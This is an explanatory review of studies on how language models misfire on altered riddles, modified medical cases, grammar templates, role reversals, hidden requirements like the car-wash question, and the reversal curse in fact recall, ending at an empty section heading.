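Psychologists call it the Einstellung effect when a problem's familiarity leads people to apply a learned solution that no longer fits. In medicine, the familiar problem may be a typical patient rather than a famous text.

In 2025, Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, announced a study that tested language models with altered puzzles and ethics cases. In the original version of one riddle, a boy is injured in a car accident with his father, and a surgeon says that the boy is their son and that they cannot operate on him. The solution is that the surgeon is his mother. The researchers changed the riddle to state that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

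Another case altered a well-known dilemma in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. In the new version, the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding them, as if they had refused. The announcement gives no rates for either mistake.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, ran a much larger test, with 5,383 matched pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The first description in a pair fits one disease. The second keeps most of the text but replaces the details that separate this disease from a close competitor, so the correct diagnosis changes. The main measure is the bias trap rate:

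bias trap rate = (pairs where the model gets the first case right and repeats that diagnosis for the second) ÷ (pairs where the model gets the first case right)

Counting only pairs whose first case the model diagnosed correctly helps rule out ignorance of the original disease, but the model could still know too little about the competing one. Four physicians examined 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1% valid, so faulty questions are unlikely to explain most errors.

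The researchers tested 17 models and report that the leading ones did well on the original cases but often fell for the altered ones. In more than 35% of its errors, GPT-5 ignored the decisive symptoms. In others, it mentioned them but analysed them too little, or explained them away to keep its initial diagnosis. These kinds of error need different remedies, since a reminder to read carefully may not help a model that has already mentioned the symptom. GPT-5 was one of the three models that vetted the pairs of cases, which might have given it an advantage.

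*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces 100 multiple-choice questions in which a detail often makes a familiar clue irrelevant. One patient takes blood thinners, which would normally suggest a brain bleed, but has no brain. Another question involves measuring blood pressure in a patient with an amputated limb. The usual response to a doubtful reading is to measure again, and o1 recommended doing so on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

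The best model scored 52%, compared with an average of 66% for five physicians. None of the models is newer than January 2025, so later ones may do better. The test also has no unaltered versions of the questions, so it is hard to tell how many errors came from the familiar clue and how many from general difficulty. Most of the physicians got 20 of the questions wrong.

### Whether a model may be correcting a typing error

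If a friend asked how a cowboy could arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday, it would be reasonable to think they had misremembered the riddle and left out the trick, because people rarely ask how something so ordinary is possible. On this view, it is helpful for a model to answer the familiar riddle.

Fascendini and colleagues discuss a related objection, that it is rational to expect a trick in a riddle because most riddles have one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether a particular question needs a trick. This reply does not answer the typing-error objection, because a model that inferred an error would have checked the question and found that it made too little sense as a riddle.

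The comparison with people is also inconclusive. The researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, so most of the remaining participants probably had no familiar version to recall. Their literal answers are therefore weak evidence of how a person who knew the original would answer.

The memorization result fits both explanations, because a model that has memorized a riddle well is more likely to repeat its answer and also better able to detect a misquotation. The result for the unpuzzles in new settings also fits both, because replacing chameleons with football fans removes the cue for the old solution and the reason to attribute the wording to a typing error.

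The models' explanations are better evidence against the objection. In one of the unpuzzles, four people and their supplies have to cross a river in a boat that carries 300 kg, instead of 100 kg as in the original. Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated a total weight of 290 kg and noted that this was within the limit. It then wrote that they could not all cross at once because the boat could carry only 300 kg, and answered that five crossings were needed. If it had taken 300 for a misprint, it should have worked with 100, but it used 300 and still gave a complicated solution.

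Another unpuzzle has two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left, so there are five ducks. The original has no chicken, and its answer is three. o1 answered three, explaining that the chicken was really one of the ducks, nicknamed "Chicken". This explanation kept the chicken but reinterpreted it to fit the old answer. However, a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, and Malek and colleagues chose some of their examples because they were amusing.

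Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried prompts that told models not to make assumptions about missing information or use outside knowledge. Five small open models improved on the altered puzzles by 4.7 to 10.1 points, and the best reached 56.4%. The lack of a larger improvement may suggest that these models had not mostly been correcting what they took to be errors in the puzzles. But small models do not always follow such instructions, and the prompts did not say that the puzzle's wording was correct.

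The objection is much weaker for the medical cases. A statement that the parents have consented does not look like a typing error, and a doctor who ignored it would be overriding a refusal that the parents never gave. The altered patient descriptions in the *MedEinst* test also have no famous original for the model to restore.

If a model suspects a mistake, it can say so and still answer the question as written. A good reply to the cowboy question would be that Monday is the day after Sunday, and it might add that in the well-known riddle he leaves on Sunday and the horse has that name. The riddle experiment discouraged such replies by asking for one definitive answer. None of these studies tested the objection directly by telling the model that the wording is exactly as intended. If most of the errors disappeared in such a test, the typing-error explanation would be much more convincing.

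## Sentence patterns, swapped roles and single striking details

Language models can give a pattern-matched answer even to a question that doesn't resemble a famous riddle. A familiar grammatical pattern can be enough to prompt one, and so can a single detail, such as a short distance, that usually settles questions of the same kind.

### Grammar and subject

Questions about the same subject often share a syntactic template, which is a sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" follows the same template but means nothing. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that a model still answered "France".

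They suspected that models learn to link a template with a topic, so that the template and the name "Paris" are enough to produce the answer. To test this, they further trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. Each kind of fact had its own template. One template for countries was "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y", where X might be Paris and Y France. They kept the wording vague so that words like "located" would not give away the topic.

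They then changed the wording of the sentences in several ways, and also put facts into templates from other subjects, such as a fact about a country into the template for genres. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed the facts correctly at these rates:

| Wording | Template from the same subject | Template from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Original words | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
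| Words with opposite meanings | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

Moving a fact into another subject's template cut accuracy by more than half, although the names were the same. The two smaller models also lost 40 to 50 points. Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference. That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a sentence with the opposite meaning had no correct ending, so "France" may have been as good as any other.

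The meaningless strings rarely produced the answer. At 13%, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" looks like an exception, at least for these models. Grammar influenced the answers, but usually only when the words made some sense together.

Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models using templates from FlanV2, a public collection of training instructions. For each example, they separated the templates that led the model to the right answer from those that did not, then reworded both groups. On a task about whether a text was positive or negative, GPT-4o scored 69% on the first group and 36% on the second when the rewording used synonyms. But the model was likely to do worse again on templates it had already failed on, whether because of confusing wording or something else. With random words, it scored 50% on both groups. The researchers could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on these templates,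 and they did not test reasoning models. Their training experiment, which is better evidence, shows that models can learn to link grammar with a subject, but not how often current models rely on such links.

### Who did what to whom

"The tiger punched the panther" and "The panther punched the tiger" contain the same words, but the answer to "Who threw the punch?" is different. Linguists call the one who acts the agent and the one acted on the patient. A model that registered only which words were present could not tell these sentences apart. A model that took the first noun as the agent would get both right but fail on "The panther was punched by the tiger".

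Early language models were poor at using this information. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, cite Ettinger (2020), who found that models' predictions were only weakly sensitive to roles. They then examined BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, four older models that had learned only to predict words. For 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author", they compared each model's internal activity on the original with its activity on a variant that kept the meaning ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and one that reversed the roles ("The author saved the lawyer"). In all four models, the reversed sentence produced activity closer to the original than the sentence with the same meaning did. People rated the sentence with the same meaning as more similar to the original.

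BERT did contain some of this information. It has components called attention heads, which control how much each word's representation draws on the other words. Denning and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from a single head whether two sentences had the same roles or reversed ones. With the best head, the classifier was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even on sentence structures it had not trained on.

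More recent models do better, though not uniformly. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, wrote 2,400 sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse. Each person appeared both as the one acting and as the one acted on, and in both first and second position, so always choosing the first noun would not work. The models answered questions like "Who treated someone?" The researchers also trained probes to read the roles from the models' internal activity at the end of each sentence.

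| Model | Correct answers | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.0% | 98.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.3% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 99.0% | 97.8% |

Qwen3.6-27B got about a fifth of the questions wrong, even though a probe could almost always read the right role from its activity. Gemma-3-27B-IT was the only post-trained model of the three, and post-training may have taught it to use this information when answering. It is also larger than the other Gemma model, so post-training may not explain all the difference.

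The high probe scores come from tests on the same pairs of nouns that the probes had trained on, so they do not show that the models have a general representation of "agent" that works for any noun. When Dawlah and colleagues trained a probe on two pairs and tested it on a third, its accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to about 28%. This is worse than guessing, which they attribute to their test setup. Probes that read the activity at the noun itself scored 59% to 64% on a new pair.

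Word order may be a stronger cue in English than in some other languages. In German, "Den Hund beißt der Mann" means that the man bites the dog, although the dog comes first. *ROLECUE* (2026), a test for models that process both images and text, uses sentences in six languages, including German, Turkish and Japanese. Some of these sentences put the person acted on first, so a model that relies on the first noun will choose the wrong person. The test also includes separate questions about the sentence and the image, which help researchers find out which one a model has misread.

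The 99% score suggests that a post-trained model can usually identify the roles in a short sentence. Misreading is therefore probably not the main reason a current assistant would go along with a question about when Lasker took the chess title from Capablanca. But that question also requires the model to compare the roles with a stored fact, which these experiments did not test.

### The car wash question

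The car-wash question has ordinary grammar and no swapped roles. Its striking detail is the short distance (50 or 100 metres, depending on the version), which would be a good reason to walk on most errands. Li and colleagues cite a February 2026 test by the company Opper AI in which 5 of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials.

To see what drives the answer, they measured how strongly seven open models preferred each option. They did not let the models write a reply. They computed the probability of each answer word and took the difference of the logarithms:

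s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

This is the log-odds of walking. A positive score means walking is more likely than driving, and each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Six of the seven models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores ranged from +2.2 to +13.8, or from odds of about 9 to 1 to about a million to 1. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which scored −2.4, or odds of about 11 to 1 for driving.

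The researchers then compared the car wash with a coffee shop at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. If needing the car were only one influence alongside distance, the score for the car wash would fall with distance much as it does for coffee, but from a lower starting point:

s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

Here d is the distance and δ is a negative number representing the effect of needing the car. The results roughly matched this formula. The table gives the scores at 10 metres, the average shift δ, and the shortest tested distance at which each model preferred to drive.

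| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Average shift | Drives to coffee from | Drives to car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | never | 3 km |
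| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

With the car wash 10 metres away, needing the car lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score for walking from +6.1 to +2.4, but the model still favoured walking by about 11 to 1. It switched to driving at 1 kilometre. The car is just as necessary at both distances, so the distance must have caused the switch. The six failing models all switched somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

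GPT-OSS-120B chose to drive at every distance, though its preference for driving grew with distance. It was right at short distances because it had little preference for walking, even for coffee 10 metres away, so a moderate shift was enough to tip its answer to driving. In a separate test, the same model answered only 31.7% of questions of this kind correctly when something had to be at the destination.

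The formula is only an approximation. For Qwen3-8B, the shift was −8.8 at 10 metres but averaged −4.9 over all distances, so the effect of needing the car was not constant. The method also made the models answer without reasoning first, and some might have noticed the problem if they had been able to write more.

Li and colleagues found similar curves for trips to a petrol station and a tyre shop. The tyre question is weaker evidence, because the expected answer is "drive" even though the car has a flat tyre. Elsewhere in the same work, they give driving on a flat tyre as an example of a plan that cannot work.

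A striking detail does not always determine a model's answer. In another test, models chose between a shop that could do a job and a cheaper one that could not. Five of six models picked the right shop at every price from $0 to $500. Price still influenced the models somewhat, but whether the shop could do the job mattered more.

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) estimates that in about 70% of the failures, the model simply treated the question as one about distance. One possible defence of the models is that offering a choice between walking and driving implies that both would work, so a listener might suppose that the car is already at the car wash. Jo quotes one reply that fits this reading, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking and added that the user could drive through the wash bay on arrival. When asked how the car would get washed if the user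 walked, the model corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases. The follow-up gives a strong hint, but the model evidently had the relevant fact.

### Other hidden requirements

The car wash is one of many cases in which an unstated requirement rules out the obvious choice. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on 142 such questions and found an average accuracy of 84.2%. Accuracy was 61.5% when the unstated requirement was that an object had to be at the destination, compared with 82% to 93% for other requirements, such as a shop being open or offering the right service. In 19 scenarios with three versions each, accuracy rose from 70.0% when the misleading detail was most prominent to 84.3% when it was least prominent.

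The best models no longer make this mistake often. In July 2026, the researchers tested ten models on CORE-100, their set of matched pairs. In the sixteen scenarios that required an object to be at the destination, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly every time, while GPT-5.4 chose correctly 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%. The car-wash question was already famous by then, which may have helped some models on similar questions.

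Gemini 3.1 Pro was less reliable on the other half of each pair, where the requirement was removed. It still acted as if the requirement applied 17% of the time. The human raters made this mistake about 10% of the time, but their ratings had also helped select the scenarios, which makes them look better than they would on a new set. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best balance of the ten models, choosing correctly 99% of the time when the requirement applied and wrongly following it 12% of the time when it did not.

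Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, report much lower scores on a different kind of question. The car wash is only their opening example. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests for plans or calculations that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today. Each request includes numbers that can lead the model to start calculating. A good reply points out the impossibility and does not supply a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did this for 54.8% of requests, GPT-5.5 for 45.5%, and the weakest of the 12 models for 8.8%.

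These figures do not show how often the models fail in everyday use, because the researchers selected and rewrote requests to make a model fail. The benchmark also had no sound requests, so the scores do not show how often the models would wrongly object to one. Models did worse on requests with more numbers. This is consistent with the numbers distracting them, but those requests may also have been harder in other ways.

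Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the knowledge they need but that the details of the task suppress it. They asked four models about the impossible part on its own, and more than 90% of the replies identified the problem. However, they tested only requests where the model had already noticed the problem in its first reply and complied anyway, so the high rate is unsurprising. The experiment does not show whether the knowledge was suppressed or missing in cases where a model had noticed nothing.

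The newest models in these studies date from the first half of 2026, so the results may not hold for the strongest models at the end of the year.

### Prompts that make the model state the goal

If the distance distracts a model from the purpose of the trip, asking it to write down the purpose first might help. Jo tried this with a template called STAR, which job candidates use to structure their interview answers. It asks for the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times with each of several prompts:

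| Prompt | Correct |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 0% |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0% |
| Role and facts about the user and car | 30% |
| Role and STAR template | 85% |
| Role, template and facts | 95% |

The facts gave the model everything relevant, including the car's location in the driveway at home, but they helped much less than the template. With the template alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct replies, and centred the task on the person in the three wrong ones. Once a model has written that the car needs to go somewhere, that text influences every later token and makes "drive" a more natural conclusion.

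The benefit disappeared in a more realistic setting. In Jo (2026), *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials of a follow-up check that used the same short prompt with the template. Jo then used the full prompt of an interview-coaching product, which had the same four steps among more than 60 lines of other instructions. The model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

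Jo argues that the longer prompt made the model give its conclusion too early. The prompt included instructions to "lead with specifics" and to keep most answers to between 30 and 60 words. A model writes its reply in order, so reasoning that comes after the answer cannot change what is already written. For example, one reply from a separate manual test began with "Short answer: Walk.", worked through the template, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

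This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed too many things at once to confirm it. The longer prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and gave it a detailed career history. Removing only the instruction to lead with specifics would test it better. Jo also did not ask Claude Sonnet 4.6 the question without a prompt, so it is unclear how much the template contributed to its perfect score.

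Neither study included a version of the question where walking was right, so the template may just have made the model more inclined to say "drive". Li and colleagues tested similar prompts on both versions of their CORE-100 scenarios. They asked four models to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt clearly helped a model tell the two versions apart. Breaking the goal into steps raised the score of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, from 0.84 to about 0.88.

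Listing the conditions made GPT-5.4 slightly worse. Its accuracy on the original questions barely improved, and it became 5 percentage points more likely to apply a requirement that was no longer there. These four models already answered at least 87% of the original questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had started at 0% on the car wash question.

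## Facts recalled in one direction only

A model can also fail on a question with no trick, odd grammar or distracting detail. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. But when someone asked in a new conversation who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, it could not name Tom Cruise.

This is an example of the reversal curse. The question is sound and the model has learned the fact, but it cannot recall the fact when the question starts from the other name. This differs from accepting a false premise, where the model should object to the question. Reversing a question also differs from swapping the roles in it. Asking for Pfeiffer's son keeps the original claim, whereas asking when Lasker took the title from Capablanca changes it.

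"A is B" is shorthand for the facts involved. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the problem more carefully. A model is trained on a fact A R B, where R is a relation such as "is the mother of", and is then asked for A given B and the inverse relation, here "is the child of". The test uses the inverse relation because exchanging A and B alone would often produce a false statement.

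### Training on invented facts

Berglund, Tong and colleagues gave the first full account of the problem in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", so that they would know exactly what a model had read about each one. Every training sentence put the name before the description for 30 of these people, and the description before the name for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings.

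The researchers further trained GPT-3 on these sentences. They added a third group of facts that appeared in both orders, in case the model could learn from them that such facts can be turned round. They then asked about the first two groups in new wordings. The largest GPT-3 model gave these results:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
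| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

A model could fail to produce the right name and still have learned something about it. Berglund and colleagues therefore gave the model a description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs, three for each of four sizes of GPT-3. In 11 of the runs, the correct name was slightly less likely on average than the random one.

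Training the smallest GPT-3 model on a larger set of 40,000 sentences did not help, and neither did switching to Llama, a family of models from Meta. The effect also appeared when Llama models were trained on instructions to give a particular answer to a question. They gave that answer more than 80% of the time when the instruction mentioned the question first, but less than 7% of the time when it mentioned the answer first.

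To see whether the problem affects real facts, the researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they asked for the children of those parents, it named the celebrity 33% of the time, even though one correct reply in ten attempts counted as a success. The second test included only parents GPT-4 had already named, so accuracy on those pairs fell to 33% from 100%, not from 79%.

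The celebrity result is weaker evidence about the cause than the result from invented facts, because the researchers could not see GPT-4's training text and could only assume that it usually mentions the celebrity before the parent.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues put each invented fact in the prompt, along with three worked examples, and asked for it in the other direction. Every size of GPT-3 scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.7% in one. The models could not do this when the fact was only in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

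When the prompt states the fact, it contains both the name and the description, so the model only has to find the name and copy it. If the fact is only in the weights, the model has to recall the name from the description alone.

Small models may need training to reverse a relation even when it is stated in the prompt. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, gave the smallest GPT-2 model, from 2019, a statement such as "A is the father of B" and had it complete "B is the son of". It was right 6% of the time, and 98.9% of the time after further training on 50,000 invented families whose relations appeared both ways. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) also describes small models that can fail to reverse a father-son fact in the prompt.

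Having a model write out facts it can recall may move them from its weights into the prompt. In an online discussion of the work by Berglund and colleagues, one commenter suggested asking GPT-4 for Pfeiffer's son and telling it to list celebrities and their mothers if it could not answer. The commenter reported that this usually produced the right answer. The model could recall each mother from her famous child, and once both names were in the text, it could use the connection in either direction.

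### Why learning one direction leaves the other unchanged

Another invented fact is that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". If the name always comes before the title in the training text, next-token prediction raises the probability of the title given the name. The model never has to predict the name from the title, so the probability of the name given the title doesn't necessarily change.

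A toy model makes this concrete. Suppose it has four tokens, and a table of weights gives the score of each possible next token after the current one. The probability of a token is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials in that row. All weights start at 0, so every token has a probability of 25%. Suppose that training on "Uriah → Melodies" then raises one weight to 5:

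| Current token | Uriah | Daphne | Melodies | Journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uriah | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Melodies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of "Melodies" after "Uriah" is now e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3), or about 98%. The probability of "Uriah" after "Melodies" is still 25%, because it depends on a different row.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved that two simple kinds of model behave much like this. The first takes one token and predicts the next, and represents each token by a fixed random vector. Its score for token y after token x is xᵀΘy, where Θ is a matrix of weights that training adjusts. The training data include many pairs in both orders, so the model has examples of reversal to learn from, but one pair appears in only one order. The researchers showed that

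L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

where L(t) is the average training loss at time t and L_rev(t) is the loss on the missing direction. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right token. The number ε can be as close to 0 as one likes, provided the vectors are long enough. If ε is 0.01 and the training loss falls to a thousandth of its starting value, the loss on the missing direction is still at least 93% of what it was.

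The second model is a single-layer version of the transformer, the usual design for language models. Every sentence has three tokens: an entity, a relation and another entity. Each entity has its own token, and all the weights start at zero. As training continues, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained direction, but in the missing direction it never rises above 1/M, the chance of guessing the right token at random from a vocabulary of M tokens.

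These assumptions leave out a lot. In the three-token sentences, the model's attention can draw on only one earlier token, so it doesn't affect the result. Real names often share tokens, and real models have many layers and much earlier training. Zhu, Huang and colleagues tested part of this gap with a 24-layer model trained on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. It learned the orders it was trained on almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the missing order of the 60 pairs.

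The proofs apply to particular training conditions, so they do not rule out reversal in left-to-right models. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that even a one-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts if certain data are added to its training set.

### Word order or a missing link between concepts

A model trained on a single fact in one direction does not learn the reverse because the training changes its weights only for that direction. It is less clear why models do not learn a general rule for reversing facts, since they see huge numbers of facts stated both ways. Perhaps they have not learned that "father" and "son" are inverse relations.

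Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested this by training small models from scratch on invented families. For most families, the text gave relations in both directions. For 500 others, it gave only one, such as "A is the father of B". Four questions about that statement separate the order of the names from the need to understand the inverse relation:

| Question | Answer | Order of the names | Needs the inverse relation |
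|---|---|---|---|
| A is the father of whom? | B | Same as in training | No |
| Who is the son of A? | B | Same as in training | Yes |
| Who is the father of B? | A | Reversed | No |
| B is the son of whom? | A | Reversed | Yes |

Accuracy on questions like "Who is the son of A?" peaked above 95%, so the models had learned how relations such as "father" and "son" correspond. They did far worse when a question reversed the order of the names in the training sentence, even on "Who is the father of B?", which uses the same relation as that sentence. Symmetric relations such as "friend" showed the same gap, although they have no separate inverse to learn. The gap almost disappeared for facts about people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders.

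This is strong evidence that word order caused the failures in these models. Reverse recall was still above zero, though, and reached about 50% at best for relations between people. This may be because each paragraph contained several sentences about a family in random order, so the second person's name sometimes came before the first person's.

If left-to-right prediction is the cause, models that don't predict left to right should not have the problem. A diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained one and found almost no gap between the directions, but they treat this result as only qualitative because their training method was not fully developed. *DiffER* (2026), however, reports a diffusion model whose accuracy fell sharply on reversed questions, so learning from both sides of a word does not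 guarantee reverse recall. The paper attributes the failure to data that favour one direction, names split into several tokens, and too few examples of each relation.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose a different explanation. A model represents a person in its early layers when the person's name is in the question, and in its later layers when the person is the answer. They suspect that models fail to bind the two representations together as one person, so "Tom's wife is Mary" and "Mary's husband is Tom" remain separate pieces of information.

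Wang and Sun tested this by removing names and representing each person and each relation as a single learned vector. They trained the models on both directions of the facts about one group of people and only one direction for another group, then tested them on the missing directions. They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a correct answer ranked first, 1/2 for one ranked second, and so on. Standard transformers scored between 0.81 and 0.98. When each person instead had a two-token name, as in ordinary text, accuracy was 0.0%.

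Shared names may cause a further problem, which Wang and Sun call entanglement. Suppose a and b are the model's representations of two people, and α and β are the patterns of activity that produce them. If one training step involves both people, a changes by approximately

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(αᵀβ) ∂L/∂b

where L is the loss and η is the size of the step. The first term is the correction meant for a. The second is a correction meant for b, and it grows with the overlap αᵀβ between the two patterns. Two people with similar names are likely to have overlapping patterns, so learning about one disturbs what the model has stored about the other.

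Wang and Sun's positive result seems to conflict with that of Zhu, Huang and colleagues, whose models also gave each entity its own token but still could not reverse facts. The scale of training may partly explain the difference. Wang and Sun trained their models for up to three million steps and gave them between 2,500 and 100,000 people to learn the rule from, compared with 140 pairs in the 24-layer experiment. They also reported the best score each model reached on the test questions at any point in training, which makes the results look somewhat better.

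Word order and binding could both be involved. A model that reads "A is the father of B" and then answers "Who is the son of A?" still goes from A to B, so it doesn't have to connect two representations of the same person. The family experiment therefore rules out ignorance of inverse relations but not a failure of binding. Word order would then predict which questions fail, and binding could explain why examples of reversal don't teach a general rule. The evidence for binding comes from small models and artificial entities, so this explanation remains a conjecture for large models.

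### Objections

Some critics think the celebrity test was unfair because a parent's name is an ambiguous cue. Someone who hears "Tom Cruise" thinks of the famous one, but several people may be called Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and none of them is famous in her own right. Pfeiffer, Cruise's mother, has also gone by other names, and the researchers conceded in the online discussion that she was a poor example. Ambiguity may well explain some of GPT-4's failures, but it can't explain the results on invented facts, where each description fitted only one person.

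OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, which may also have lowered its score. A question about an unknown woman's children seems more likely to trigger that caution than one about a film star's parents. Berglund and colleagues therefore ran the test on the original Llama models, which had no post-training. All of them were much better at naming the parent than the child, so privacy training cannot be the whole explanation.

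Another objection is that "A is B" often cannot be reversed. A model that reversed every such sentence would turn "the apple is red" into "red is the apple". Zhu, Huang and colleagues similarly note that a training method that treated both directions alike might teach a model to write "tall is John". But a model can use the link between A and B without accepting every reversal. If it has read that A is the composer of B, it should give A at least a slightly higher probability when B comes up. Berglund and colleagues found no such increase.

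People also recall better in one direction. Most can say the alphabet forwards much more easily than backwards, and experiments on lists show a similar difference. One of the researchers suggested in the discussion that people have the reversal curse too, but less severely because of how they learn facts. Someone learning Spanish might repeat "casa, house, casa, house" and so practise both directions. Berglund and colleagues say they know of no human effect as stark as the one in GPT-3.

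People may not find the celebrity questions harder in reverse. One commenter predicted that they would find them easier, because many people might recognize Pfeiffer's name without being able to recall it. Nobody in the discussion reported testing this.

The most practical criticism is that the curse rarely matters, because people will write about the facts they care about in both orders, and a model will learn both. The researchers accepted this for common knowledge, but replied that important facts can be new or little noticed, particularly in science. If only a few papers in the training data describe a discovery, they might state it in only one order.

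### Tests on newer models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question asks for the item that comes later in the Wikipedia passage, and a reverse question asks for the earlier one.

The researchers checked whether each model had stored the fact by showing it the passage up to the missing item and asking it either to continue the passage or to answer a question about that item. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions about its stored facts, but only 74% of reverse ones. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions.

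Extended reasoning raised GPT-5's score by about 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, cutting the gap from 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, the models did about as well in the reverse direction as in the direct one, or better. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have learned the connection in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one.

The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If "Oasis" is among the options, the model can recall where Oasis first played and check whether it matches the question, which uses only the direction it already knows. Extended reasoning could work similarly if the model thinks of several bands and checks each one. The initial test of storage also required the later item as the answer, so it does not show that the reverse connection was stored.

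GPT-5's gap is much smaller than GPT-4's gap on celebrity questions, but the two sets of questions differ too much to show how much models have improved. Many Wikipedia facts probably also appear elsewhere in the opposite order, so a model may have learned them in both directions. Invented facts avoid this problem, and models trained on them still show the reversal curse. Ma and colleagues found almost no reverse recall in a one-billion-parameter model trained on one direction only. The best models of late 2026 are far larger, and it remains unclear how well they would reverse a fact they had learned in only one order.

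A model may be unable to recall a stored fact even when the question isn't reversed. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught a small model the capitals of invented countries in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y." The model completed such sentences correctly 99.5% of the time, but never gave the capital after a list entry such as "- Capital of X:". Another model was first trained on different facts in five formats, which didn't include list entries of this kind. After the same training on the new capitals, it completed 97.7% of the list entries correctly.

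The first model had clearly stored the capitals. When the researchers replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state from the ordinary sentence, its accuracy on list entries rose from 0% to 96.3%. Reversed facts may be harder to reach. Jang and colleagues changed the format but kept the country before the capital, so the model could still use the connection it had learned. It might not have learned a connection from the capital back to the country.

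### When a model rejects a true premise

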